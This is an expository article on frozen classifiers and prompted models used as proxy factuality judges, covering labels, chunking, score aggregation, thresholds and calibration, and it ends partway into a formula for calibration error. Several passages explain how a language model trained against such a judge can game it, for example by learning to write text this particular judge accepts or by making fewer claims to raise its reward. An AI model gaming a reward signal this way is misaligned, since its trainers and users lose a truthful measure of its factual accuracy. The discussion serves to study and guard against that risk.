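# Frozen classifiers as proxy factuality judges, and the circularity risk when they also guide training

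## What a frozen factuality judge is and what it stands in for

A factuality judge is a program that assesses whether a piece of text, usually written by a language model, is factually supported. Most judges are classifiers, models trained to sort inputs into categories, in this case "supported" and "unsupported". A judge is frozen when its weights (the numbers set by training), input format and threshold (the minimum score that counts as "supported") stay fixed while it scores text. Researchers and companies use frozen judges in place of human readers, mostly because language models write far more text than anyone can pay people to check.

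A summarization system condensed part of a CNN article about the Brazilian model Gisele Bündchen's last catwalk show to one sentence: Bündchen wrote about her fashion career on her Instagram account. Human annotators labelled that sentence faithful to the article. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text implies another, compared it with six sentences from the article. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gave 0.996 to the article sentence that mentions Instagram and 0.006 or less to the other five. In this case, the classifier's high score agreed with the human label and could have replaced it.

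*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) prints that case beside a less comfortable one. The second article reports a speech by David Lipton, second in command at the International Monetary Fund. In the summary, the head of the Fund warns that the world economy is at a "delicate juncture" and that the outlook is deteriorating. Annotators labelled this faithful too, but the same classifier gave none of the printed article sentences more than 0.103. The summary fuses material from several sentences, and no single one of them implies the whole. At a threshold of 0.5 it would go down as unsupported. (It isn't obvious that the annotators were right, either: the article's second in command has become the head.)

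### Gold labels and proxy labels

The annotators' verdict is a gold label, meaning a factuality judgment that people make under a written protocol. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), for example, three annotators read the question and the model's full response, inspected candidate evidence, and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For every verdict they recorded the web address and passage they had relied on, and in refuted claims they marked the words that were wrong. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. That agreement is good, though the two people were given the relevant passage and didn't have to find it themselves.

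Annotators agree less on harder material. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark model-written summaries for hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support. The summaries were deliberately difficult, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed on them. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, their agreement on some material fell as low as 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure rose only after they met and argued.

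Agreement is better on ordinary summaries, but not by as much as one would hope. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) pooled six datasets of human-labelled summaries. Four came with an agreement figure (Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance), ranging from 0.53 to 0.80. Such datasets typically collect three judgments per summary, but earlier work cited there found that high agreement can take as many as eight. The Bündchen verdict comes from one of the six, FactCC, where crowd workers disagreed so much that the researchers labelled the validation and test summaries themselves.

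Cost is another reason to use models instead of human annotators. *MUCH* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of factual claims in several languages, describes human annotation as the gold standard but too expensive to extend to more data or more languages. It instead used two OpenAI models to label every claim independently, for roughly 50 dollars in total.

A gold label also applies only to the output that somebody read, so when a lab trains a new version of its model, the new outputs have to be labelled from scratch. *FACTUM* (2026), which studies how false citations arise inside language models, needed labels for the same outputs whose internal computation it had traced, so no existing dataset would do. It used a large language model as the labeller and checked 100 of the model's judgments against two human assessors. The assessors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71 on average,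 and the model agreed with them at 0.68.

A proxy label is the frozen judge's verdict, used in place of a gold label. It replaces only the annotator's final verdict. The judge doesn't search for evidence beyond what it receives, no second reader checks its verdict, and it usually gives no reason. Gold labels contain mistakes as well. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, reread 100 randomly chosen examples from published human-labelled datasets and found wrong labels on 10. "Gold" describes the role a label plays in an experiment. Gold labels are still the standard for proxy labels, because a proxy label is useful only to the extent that it matches what careful people would have decided.

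### Faithfulness and factual correctness

People judging a text need to know whether they are judging its faithfulness or its factual correctness. A text is faithful if a given source supports it, and factually correct if it is true, whether or not the source supports it. The documentation for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, a small open classifier from a company that sells retrieval and summarization software, gives an example in which the source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the text to be judged is "The capital of France is Paris." The text is correct but unfaithful, so a judge of faithfulness should give it a low score, and the classifier gives it 0.0111 out of 1.

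Honovich and colleagues defend the strict reading, in which a claim is judged only against its source. They argue that deciding whether a passage supports a claim is a better-defined task than deciding whether the claim is true of the world, which depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever decides. Like much of the field, they also use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. Readers should therefore check whether a "factuality score" in this literature was computed using a source document, because quite often it is a faithfulness score.

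How much the choice matters depends on what models add when they depart from the source. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators marked the unfaithful words in each summary and recorded whether these misrepresented the article (intrinsic) or added material from outside it (extrinsic). Even the BBC reference summaries often contained outside material, because they were the introductory sentences printed above each article. Most of what the summarization models of the time added was wrong, so in practice unfaithful text could be treated as false.

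By 2024 that shortcut had stopped working for some models. Bao and colleagues gave a separate label, "benign", to unfaithful content that world knowledge or common sense supports. On the same deliberately hard summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate was 49% when they counted only the clearly unwanted cases and 84% when they also counted doubtful and benign ones. Under the broader count, its rank among ten models fell from fourth to seventh.

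### Kinds of judge

An entailment classifier, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To use one as a faithfulness judge, researchers enter the source as the premise and the output being judged as the hypothesis. The order matters because "I visited Iowa" implies "I visited the United States", but not the other way round. These classifiers can require very little computation. Vectara reports a run time of about a second and a half on an ordinary processor for an input of 2,000 tokens (word fragments).

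Classifiers trained for fact checking take the same kind of pair but learn from claims matched with evidence or from deliberately corrupted summaries. FactCC, which is both a classifier and a dataset, learned from a million rule-generated examples. Paraphrased sentences counted as consistent and negated ones as inconsistent, so no human had to label the training set. Fact-checking and entailment classifiers overlap. The model that scored the Bündchen summary is an entailment classifier, but its training data included VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia revisions.

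A truthfulness classifier is meant to judge whether an answer is factually correct without consulting a source. The best-known one came with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The classifier is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human verdicts to predict, from a question and an answer, whether a human would call the answer true. Its input contains no reference text to fill gaps in its knowledge, so it has to rely on what is already in its weights.

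A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token, and predicts whether the output is unsupported. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained and tuned their probes on 10,500 answers from LLaMA-2-7B, using the hidden states of all 32 layers, and kept another 5,000 answers for testing. No human labelled any of the answers. The training labels came from another language model, Mistral-7B, so the probes approximate Mistral-7B's judgments, which are themselves a proxy for factuality. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which trains its probes on GPT-5-mini's verdicts, acknowledges that a probe trained this way could learn the labelling model's quirks instead of factual error.

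Mistral-7B and GPT-5-mini are used here as prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed in ordinary words ("is this answer fully supported by the passage?") to write out a verdict. A prompted judge needs no training for the task and handles material that simpler methods cannot. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects hallucinations from individual neurons, uses one to label every answer to TruthfulQA because a true answer may share hardly any words with the reference answers.

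The drawback of a prompted judge is that its results can vary in more ways. A classifier always returns a number, whereas a prompted judge sometimes returns no usable verdict, in which case the *NeuroActiSep* pipeline asks it five more times and takes the majority. The choice of model also matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the same prompting method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts) of 61% with one language model and 84% with another. A prompted model therefore counts as a frozen judge only if its version and its prompt are both fixed.

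### What freezing fixes

A frozen classifier gives the same input the same verdict today and next year, so two teams can compare scores, and nobody can blame a bad result on a change in the judge. Prompted judges are only approximately this consistent, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. A served model processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and those other requests can slightly alter the arithmetic, which can change the verdict. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which three identical runs of one judge diverged on between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdict pairs.

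Their judge assesses breaches of professional ethics codes, not facts, but their way of freezing it also applies to factuality judges. They fixed it before any human labels existed and did not change it afterward. This prevents a developer from quietly adjusting the judge until it agrees with the people who are supposed to check it.

Freezing a judge fixes its weights but not the texts it reads, and a judge that is right about one model's outputs may be wrong about another's. With identical weights, Vectara's open classifier has a balanced accuracy of 77% on summaries from older systems (T5, BART and Pegasus) and 64% on a set from later models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The two sets also differ in their articles and annotators, so the newer models' writing may not explain the whole drop. Either way, a frozen judge that makes an error on some kind of sentence will repeat it whenever that sentence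 turns up, and freezing doesn't control how often that happens.

### Four uses, and one that closes a loop

The simplest use of a judge is to report a score. On Vectara's public leaderboard, language models summarize a fixed set of articles, and a commercial classifier related to Vectara's open one scores each summary. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A team can also use a judge to filter data, by scoring texts and removing the low-scoring ones before training a model on the rest. Honovich and colleagues had this use in mind for the metrics they tested. Judges can also select among several answers from a model, so that the user gets the highest-scoring one. But Laban and colleagues describe an early attempt in which reranking summaries by their entailment scores could increase the number of consistency errors.

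The last use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for acting. Given a prompt and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The policy generates an output, the judge scores it, and that score is the reward used to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over thousands of repetitions, the policy drifts towards whatever scores well. By 2018, researchers were training summarizers with rewards based partly on entailment scores.

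Left alone, a policy can drift a long way, into text that scores well and reads like nothing a person would write. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

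Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is now 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular answer. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3, so an answer that the judge scores at 0.9 earns a reward of about 0.6 in training. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the answer is true, so it applies at the same rate to a move towards accuracy and a move towards fooling the judge.

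After training, someone has to find out whether the policy became more factual, and the easiest tool to use is the judge that supplied the reward. If that judge now passes a larger share of the outputs, it could mean that careful annotators would also call a larger share supported, or only that the policy has learned to write what this particular judge accepts.

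## How the judge turns a text into a score

Which texts a judge accepts depends on both its classifier and how the classifier is used. Before running it, someone has to decide how much text to judge at once and what evidence to provide with it. Afterwards, they usually have to choose how to combine several scores into one. Two teams can use the same frozen weights and report different factuality rates because they made these choices differently.

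### Choosing the unit

The judge can score the whole text, a sentence, or an atomic claim, which is a short statement containing a single fact. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small fact-checking classifiers, illustrates the difference with a summary sentence reporting that some airlines call weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects the labor one. The sentence contains four atomic claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong. A judge that scores the whole sentence has to detect that one error, while separate scores for the four claims would also show where it is.

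Splitting a text into atomic claims means running the classifier many more times. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 claims, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, averaged over ten datasets, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4.

Splitting a text into parts looks more useful when the alternative is expensive. *PremiseCheck* (2026) is a system that splits each peer-review comment into parts before checking its factual claims. It performed as well as GPT-5.5 did when judging whole comments, at about half the cost.

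### Finding the evidence

The judge compares a text with evidence, which for a summary is the article being summarized. For a question with a known answer, the evidence can be the reference answer. When a model answers from memory and there is no article or reference answer, a search system has to fetch passages for the judge to use as evidence.

That search can cost more than the judging. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which had agents fact-check misinformation written by language models, attributes about two-thirds of the checking cost to web searches. An article from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to generate and an estimated 17.9 cents to check, including 11.5 cents for searches. Replacing the agent's language model with a free classifier would therefore save only about a third of the checking cost. The search engine can also change while the judge stays frozen, so the same weights can give the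 same claim a different verdict if next year's search returns different passages.

If the search misses the passage that supports a true claim, the claim gets a low score, just as a false one would. Most of these judges put "the evidence contradicts this" and "the evidence doesn't mention this" into one class, unsupported, so the score doesn't show whether the claim is false or the search failed. Human labels can also be mismatched with the retrieved evidence. *MiniCheck* left a well-known set of labelled biographies out of its benchmark because the annotators might have consulted different articles from the ones the search system retrieved. A noticeable fraction of the labels looked wrong when judged against the retrieved articles.

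A claim can also lose its context when extracted from the text. "He resigned in 2019" is clear in a paragraph about one minister but nearly useless as a search query, and a passage about another man who resigned that year might support it. The usual remedy is decontextualization, which means rewriting the claim so that it makes sense alone. When GPT-4 did this for seven of the datasets in *MiniCheck*, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, yet average accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. This is weak evidence against decontextualization, because each claim in those datasets already came with its document, so the rewriting could not improve the search.

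### Splitting a long source

Many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text at once. RoBERTa, the language model inside several of them, accepts at most 512 tokens, so AlignScore, which is built on RoBERTa, splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens. The best MiniCheck model uses chunks of about 500 words. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, normally splits the source into single sentences.

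Classifiers trained on short texts tend to work better on short chunks. Laban and colleagues tested an entailment classifier trained only on MNLI, a crowd-written dataset of mostly sentence pairs. Its balanced accuracy was 56.4% when it compared whole articles with whole summaries, and 70.3% when it compared them sentence by sentence. A classifier also trained on VitaminC, the dataset of Wikipedia revisions, reached 72.1% either way. So splitting the texts partly made up for what the MNLI classifier's training lacked.

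Splitting a document can leave the support for a claim spread across different chunks. In one of MiniCheck's training documents, a stadium in Tijuana used to hold 1,500 spectators and a renovation doubled its seating. Together these facts imply a capacity of 3,000. If a chunk boundary falls between them, neither chunk implies that figure, and the claim fails even though the document supports it. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its benchmark contains no cases where the evidence lies far apart in a document or across several documents, so a high score there doesn't show that a judge can handle such cases.

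The alternative is to read everything in one pass. Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, trained classifiers to do this for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Vectara's open classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, accepts a source of any length, but it was less accurate on longer sources when Vectara tested it on summaries of broadcast interviews in *Hallucination Detection*. Its balanced accuracy was 71.6% when the source was under 4,608 characters and 62.6% when it was longer, and the share of unsupported outputs that it passed rose from 47% to 67%. The balanced accuracy of Vectara's paid classifier, HHEM-2.3, stayed at about 78%.

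On council meetings, however, both classifiers did better with the longer sources. The open one went from 63.4% to 78.6%. Something besides length must differ between the short and long meetings, but Vectara doesn't explain the reversal.

### Scoring one pair

The classifier now receives one piece of evidence $e$ and one claim $c$, and produces a raw number for each possible label. With two labels, the standard conversion to a probability is

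$$s(e,c) = P(\text{supported} \mid e,c) = \frac{\exp(z_1)}{\exp(z_0)+\exp(z_1)}$$

where $z_1$ is the raw number for "supported" and $z_0$ the one for "unsupported". If $z_1$ is 2 and $z_0$ is 0, the score is 0.88. A three-way entailment classifier works in the same way, with the probability of "entailment" as the score. Some judges built on T5, a Google model that writes text, instead use the probability that the model's next token will be "1". The best MiniCheck model is one of them.

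The score is a probability only in the sense that training pushed it towards 1 on examples labelled "supported" and towards 0 on the rest. Its meaning on new text depends on those examples.

The TRUE model is named after the study by Honovich and colleagues, who fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses meant to make the best models of the time fail. The downloadable model is a different one, and its model card, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six other datasets instead of Adversarial NLI, so "the TRUE model" in a later paper may mean either.

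Some of the six training datasets are useful for this task. PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, for instance because a record's producer and drummer have been swapped, which should make a classifier rely less on word overlap. Others are a poor match for long documents, such as SNLI, which consists of short image captions and sentences about them. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, the downloadable model scored 87.2% on Wikipedia passages of about 100 words and 55.3% on meeting transcripts of about 900 words. One would expect such a drop from that training, although the two test sets differ in more than length.

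AlignScore's training data was far more varied. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes data from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase, information retrieval and summarization. Every example was converted into a pair of texts with a label, which could be yes or no, a three-way choice, or a number between 0 and 1. Agarwal reports 4.7 million examples in total. This breadth may be a drawback because one of the seven tasks, semantic similarity, measures how alike two texts are, and a text can closely resemble its source without being supported by it.

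MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from Adversarial NLI. Its builders designed the synthetic examples so that a classifier would have to combine sentences to check a claim. GPT-3.5 first divided a real claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that imply it only when read together, and then a document containing all the sentences. To get an unsupported example, GPT-4 wrote the document again with one sentence left out. In one case, leaving out the renovation of a Tijuana stadium removed the support for its capacity of 3,000. Just over half of these rewritten documents still supported the claim in some other way, so the builders discarded them.

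The builders made the other half of the synthetic data from news articles. GPT-4 summarized each third of an article in one sentence, which served as a claim. The builders then removed sentences from the source one at a time, and GPT-4 checked whether the remaining text still supported the claim.

Without these synthetic examples, MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. But MiniCheck also learned from GPT-4's labels of what counts as support, including the wrong ones. Three of MiniCheck's developers reread 80 of the examples and, after settling their disagreements, found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Individual human readers did somewhat better, labeling 85% to 88% correctly. Many of the disputed cases were judgment calls, such as whether a couple who lived in a Scottish village after their wedding had also married there.

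Only HHEM has a clear line of versions. The current open version is HHEM-2.1-Open, based on a small model related to T5, and the commercial one is HHEM-2.3. Vectara's launch announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, compares versions 1.0 and 2.1 on a summary of the film *Boyhood* that named a director and two writers, none of whom appeared in the source. Version 1.0 scored the summary 0.98 and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Vectara's model card gives the base model and the exact wording of the input but not the training data, so users have to test the classifier to learn how it behaves.

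### Combining the scores

With a source in $k$ chunks and a text of $n$ claims, the judge has $k \times n$ scores. The usual first step is to keep the highest score for each claim, on the reasoning that one supporting passage is enough:

$$s_i = \max_{j} \, s(e_j, c_i)$$

Then the claims have to become one number for the text. Two common rules are the mean and the minimum:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad S_{\min} = \min_i \, s_i$$

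Laban and colleagues print the scores for a summary of three sentences, checked against an article of four. The third summary sentence is unsupported.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
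| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes under the mean and fails under the minimum, although the classifier and all twelve scores are the same. The classifier did worse without splitting, giving 0.91 when it read the whole article and the whole summary at once.

The longer a text is, the less each invented sentence lowers its mean score. A ten-sentence answer with four inventions that score 0 and six sentences that score 1 has a mean of 0.6, so it passes. Human labels usually don't work this way. For two of the summary collections in their benchmark, Honovich and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if every sentence in it was, which corresponds to taking the minimum sentence score.

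Figures in *MiniCheck* suggest how much this can matter. AlignScore normally averages over sentences, and on CNN summaries, which run to several sentences, its balanced accuracy was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. When the researchers split the same summaries into atomic claims and required every claim to pass, it rose to 65.6%. SummaC's simplest version, which also averages, went from 51.1% to 62.4%. On the one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, where there is nothing to average, AlignScore lost about three points from the same change. The researchers changed the unit and the rule together, so this isn't a clean test of the rule, but the pattern fits. (A threshold chosen for the CNN data brought AlignScore to 62.6% without any splitting.)

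Taking the minimum claim score, by contrast, penalizes longer texts even when every claim is supported. Suppose the judge passes 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent. A text of 20 supported claims then passes $0.95^{20}$ of the time, or about 36%. A policy trained on this score could increase its reward by making fewer claims.

Taking the highest score over chunks also makes an unsupported claim more likely to pass as the source gets longer. Suppose such a claim has a 1% chance of getting a passing score from any given sentence of the source. The news articles Laban and colleagues used to time their method average 33 sentences. If the errors are again independent, the claim has a $1 - 0.99^{33}$, or 28%, chance of passing on at least one sentence. Errors on neighbouring sentences are probably not independent, so the real figure may be lower.

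SummaC's more elaborate version uses all the entailment scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It relies on an existing entailment classifier and trains only a small layer on top. For each summary sentence, it counts how many article sentences scored in each of 50 narrow bands, and the layer uses 50 weights to turn those counts into one score. The weights are learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificially corrupted summaries. Balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% with the plain maximum to 74.4%. The method still averages over summary sentences at the end, so it can miss a single unsupported sentence in a long summary.

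### What a prompted judge costs instead

In 2024, the best MiniCheck model, a small classifier, labelled a test set of 13,000 claims for 24 cents of computing time, while GPT-4 cost $107 and was only 0.6 points more accurate. By Vectara's own timing, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds to score a long input, while a popular evaluation toolkit that called GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds. At those speeds, scoring a million such outputs one after another in a training run would take about a week with HHEM-2.1 and more than a year with the toolkit at its slowest.

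Prices have changed since then, but the gap remains. *PremiseCheck* lists Jev, a verifier that returns a probability and writes no text, at $0.042 per million input tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the rate *VEX-Bench* used, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A million checks of 1,000 input tokens each would cost $42 with Jev and $3,000 with Sonnet, excluding Sonnet's output.

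It is less clear whether spending more improves accuracy. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that Jev and a frontier language model tied on its main measure but made different mistakes, so it proposes a cascade in which the cheap verifier decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to the expensive model. But *PremiseCheck* tested a cascade that cost about three-quarters as much as using GPT-5.5 for everything and was less accurate than the cheaper method of splitting each comment.

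Price is also a poor guide to quality among prompted judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them on whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging relevance.

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on the same evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of 300 claims, while one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, and many of those 151 did have support. Such caution would be useful in some settings, but a frozen judge with this tendency will keep rejecting supported claims.

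Small classifiers are not always more accurate than prompted judges. On a new benchmark with unusually long contexts, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that an ordinary prompted judge was competitive with specialized detectors, and that all of them had ample room to improve. Progress has also been uneven across datasets. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the six systems with the best averages on MiniCheck's benchmark score between 63.9 and 67.8 on its CNN summaries, below the 69.9 that MiniCheck's own best model scored in 2024.

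## How the threshold is set

Someone must pick a threshold to turn the judge's scores into verdicts. That choice can double the reported error rate, even when the texts and the judge's weights stay the same. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, and the team tries thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims flagged (of 900) | 45 | 135 |
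| Unsupported claims flagged (of 100) | 70 | 90 |
| Reported error rate | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 40% |
| True-accept rate | 95% | 85% |
| False-accept rate | 30% | 10% |

The true error rate is 10% in both columns. With a threshold of 0.5, the reported rate is only 1.5 points too high. This is partly luck, because the judge wrongly flags 45 supported claims and misses 30 unsupported ones, and these errors mostly cancel.

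A team could look for the threshold at which the two kinds of error cancel. Suppose that at 0.45 the judge flags 35 supported and 65 unsupported claims out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 10%. If the team then switches to a model that makes half as many errors, and the judge's true-accept and false-accept rates stay the same, the judge will flag about 6.9% of claims when only 5% are unsupported.

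### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and cost

Plain accuracy favours 0.5 in this example, since the judge labels 92.5% of the claims correctly at that threshold and 85.5% at 0.8. Balanced accuracy, which gives the supported and the unsupported claims equal weight, favours 0.8:

$$\text{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + (1-b)\big)$$

where $a$ is the true-accept rate and $b$ the false-accept rate. That gives 82.5% at the lower threshold and 87.5% at the higher one.

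Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for their benchmark because the share of consistent summaries in its six datasets ranges from under 7% to about 91%. On the most lopsided datasets, a judge that always gave the more common label would be over 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

The drawback is that balanced accuracy implicitly sets how much each kind of error counts. In the example, the 100 unsupported claims carry as much weight as the 900 supported ones, so missing one unsupported claim counts as much as wrongly flagging nine supported ones. On the dataset where under 7% of summaries are consistent, one false rejection instead counts as much as 14 false acceptances, and few teams would deliberately choose either ratio.

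It is better to state the loss from each type of error explicitly. If a false acceptance has loss $C_{fa}$ and a false rejection has loss $C_{fr}$, the total loss is $30\,C_{fa} + 45\,C_{fr}$ at a threshold of 0.5 and $10\,C_{fa} + 135\,C_{fr}$ at 0.8. The higher threshold gives a lower total when a false acceptance is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false rejection. That may well be true for medical advice, but probably not for a filter that discards training examples when many more are available.

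### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve does not require choosing a threshold. It plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate at every possible threshold, and the two columns above are two points on such a curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

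Honovich and colleagues report AUC for this reason, but when a dataset had separate development and test sets, they also tuned a threshold on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set. The two measures can rank methods differently. On one collection of news summaries, QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the source and the summary, had a higher AUC (86.4 out of 100) than the text-similarity model BLEURT (83.2). At the tuned thresholds, however, QuestEval was less accurate (73.0%) than BLEURT (76.6%).

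AUC, like the true and false positive rates it is calculated from, also does not reflect how common unsupported text is. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, tested a fine-tuned detector on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest, which looks respectable on an ROC curve. But if each hallucination is in a different review, there were about 250 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags were correct.

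Pooling data across tasks can also inflate a judge's AUC. If one task produces many hallucinations and another few, the judge can score well partly by telling the tasks apart. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states of an observer model, which reads answers written by other models. AUC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks.

### Default and tuned thresholds

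The simplest choice is the midpoint of the judge's scale, usually 0.5. *MiniCheck* used it for every judge on its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, so that the judges would work on a new task without labelled examples from it. It also reports that most judges give scores near the ends of the scale, so small adjustments to the threshold hardly matter.

Tuning a separate threshold on each of the ten datasets raised the average balanced accuracy of MiniCheck's own best model only from 74.7% to 75.1%. The same tuning raised the more elaborate version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%. That version was behind the simpler version of SummaC at a threshold of 0.5 and ahead of it after tuning.

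Without its synthetic training examples, MiniCheck lost nearly 15 points at the default threshold of 0.5, but only six with tuned thresholds, falling from 75.1% to 69.1%. More than half of the apparent benefit of the synthetic data therefore came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, which a few labelled examples might have achieved with less effort.

Laban and colleagues tuned one threshold per dataset on its validation half and tested it on the other half. Three datasets had no such split, so they separated the even-numbered summaries from the odd-numbered ones, which gave both halves the same summarizers and a similar share of consistent summaries. This is a fair way to compare judges, but it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on a summarizer whose output nobody has labelled yet.

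*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared both policies on AggreFact, which combines nine datasets of labelled summaries. For every judge whose thresholds the paper examined, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC ones. The BBC summaries rephrase more, so even the faithful ones get low scores. The CNN summaries stay close to the article's wording, and even a small departure may be an error. A single threshold for both has to be a compromise.

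The choice of policy also changed which judge looked best. On CNN summaries from the newest systems in the benchmark, the elaborate version of SummaC came first of five trained judges with tuned thresholds, at 70.3%, and last with a single threshold, at 61.0%. QuestEval moved the other way, from 63.7% to 70.2%. It's odd for a judge to improve when it has fewer thresholds to work with. One plausible reason is that the validation set had only 459 such summaries, spread over several datasets, so each tuned threshold depended on few examples. (The single-threshold figures have margins of three to four points either way, so nobody should take the exact order too seriously.)

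*MiniCheck*'s results show the same danger. Tuning the threshold made its best model do slightly worse on four of the ten datasets. It also lowered the score of DAE, which checks grammatical relations between words, from 69.5% to 63.2% on summaries of council meetings.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small labelled set. The team divides it into five parts, for example, tunes the threshold on four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. If the best threshold jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 between rounds, the team needs more labels. The parts should not share source documents, since several summaries of one article tend to be right or wrong together. If the judge will score outputs from a new generator, each part should contain a different generator's outputs.

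### Tuning on the outputs being reported

Tuning the threshold on the outputs whose score the team wants to publish, instead of on a separate validation set, inflates that score. For example, suppose a judge gives random scores to 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims. If the team chooses the best threshold after seeing the labels, the judge's balanced accuracy on those 40 claims will average about 59%. On new claims it will be 50%, because the extra nine points came from fitting the threshold to chance.

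Setting the threshold to match the error rate in the labels is no better. If annotators found 10% of the outputs unsupported and the team moves the threshold until the judge flags 10%, the published figure is the annotators' figure, and the judge has added nothing to it. The matching rates are not evidence that the judge works, because the threshold was chosen to make them match.

Without labels, the circularity is harder to see. If a team expects an error rate of about 10% and chooses the threshold that flags 10% of the outputs, the rate it reports is the one it assumed. A team might also choose a new threshold for each version of its model. In the example, it could score the old model at a threshold of 0.8 and the new one at 0.5, and report that errors fell from 22.5% to 11.5% even though both models had written the same 1,000 claims. The definition of a frozen judge therefore includes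 the threshold. A team should choose the threshold on other labelled data and record it before scoring the outputs it will report.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that among claims scoring about 0.8, about 80% are supported. To test this, a team sorts labelled claims into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share that annotators called supported. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

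$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\,\bar{s}_k - \bar{y}_k\,\big|$$

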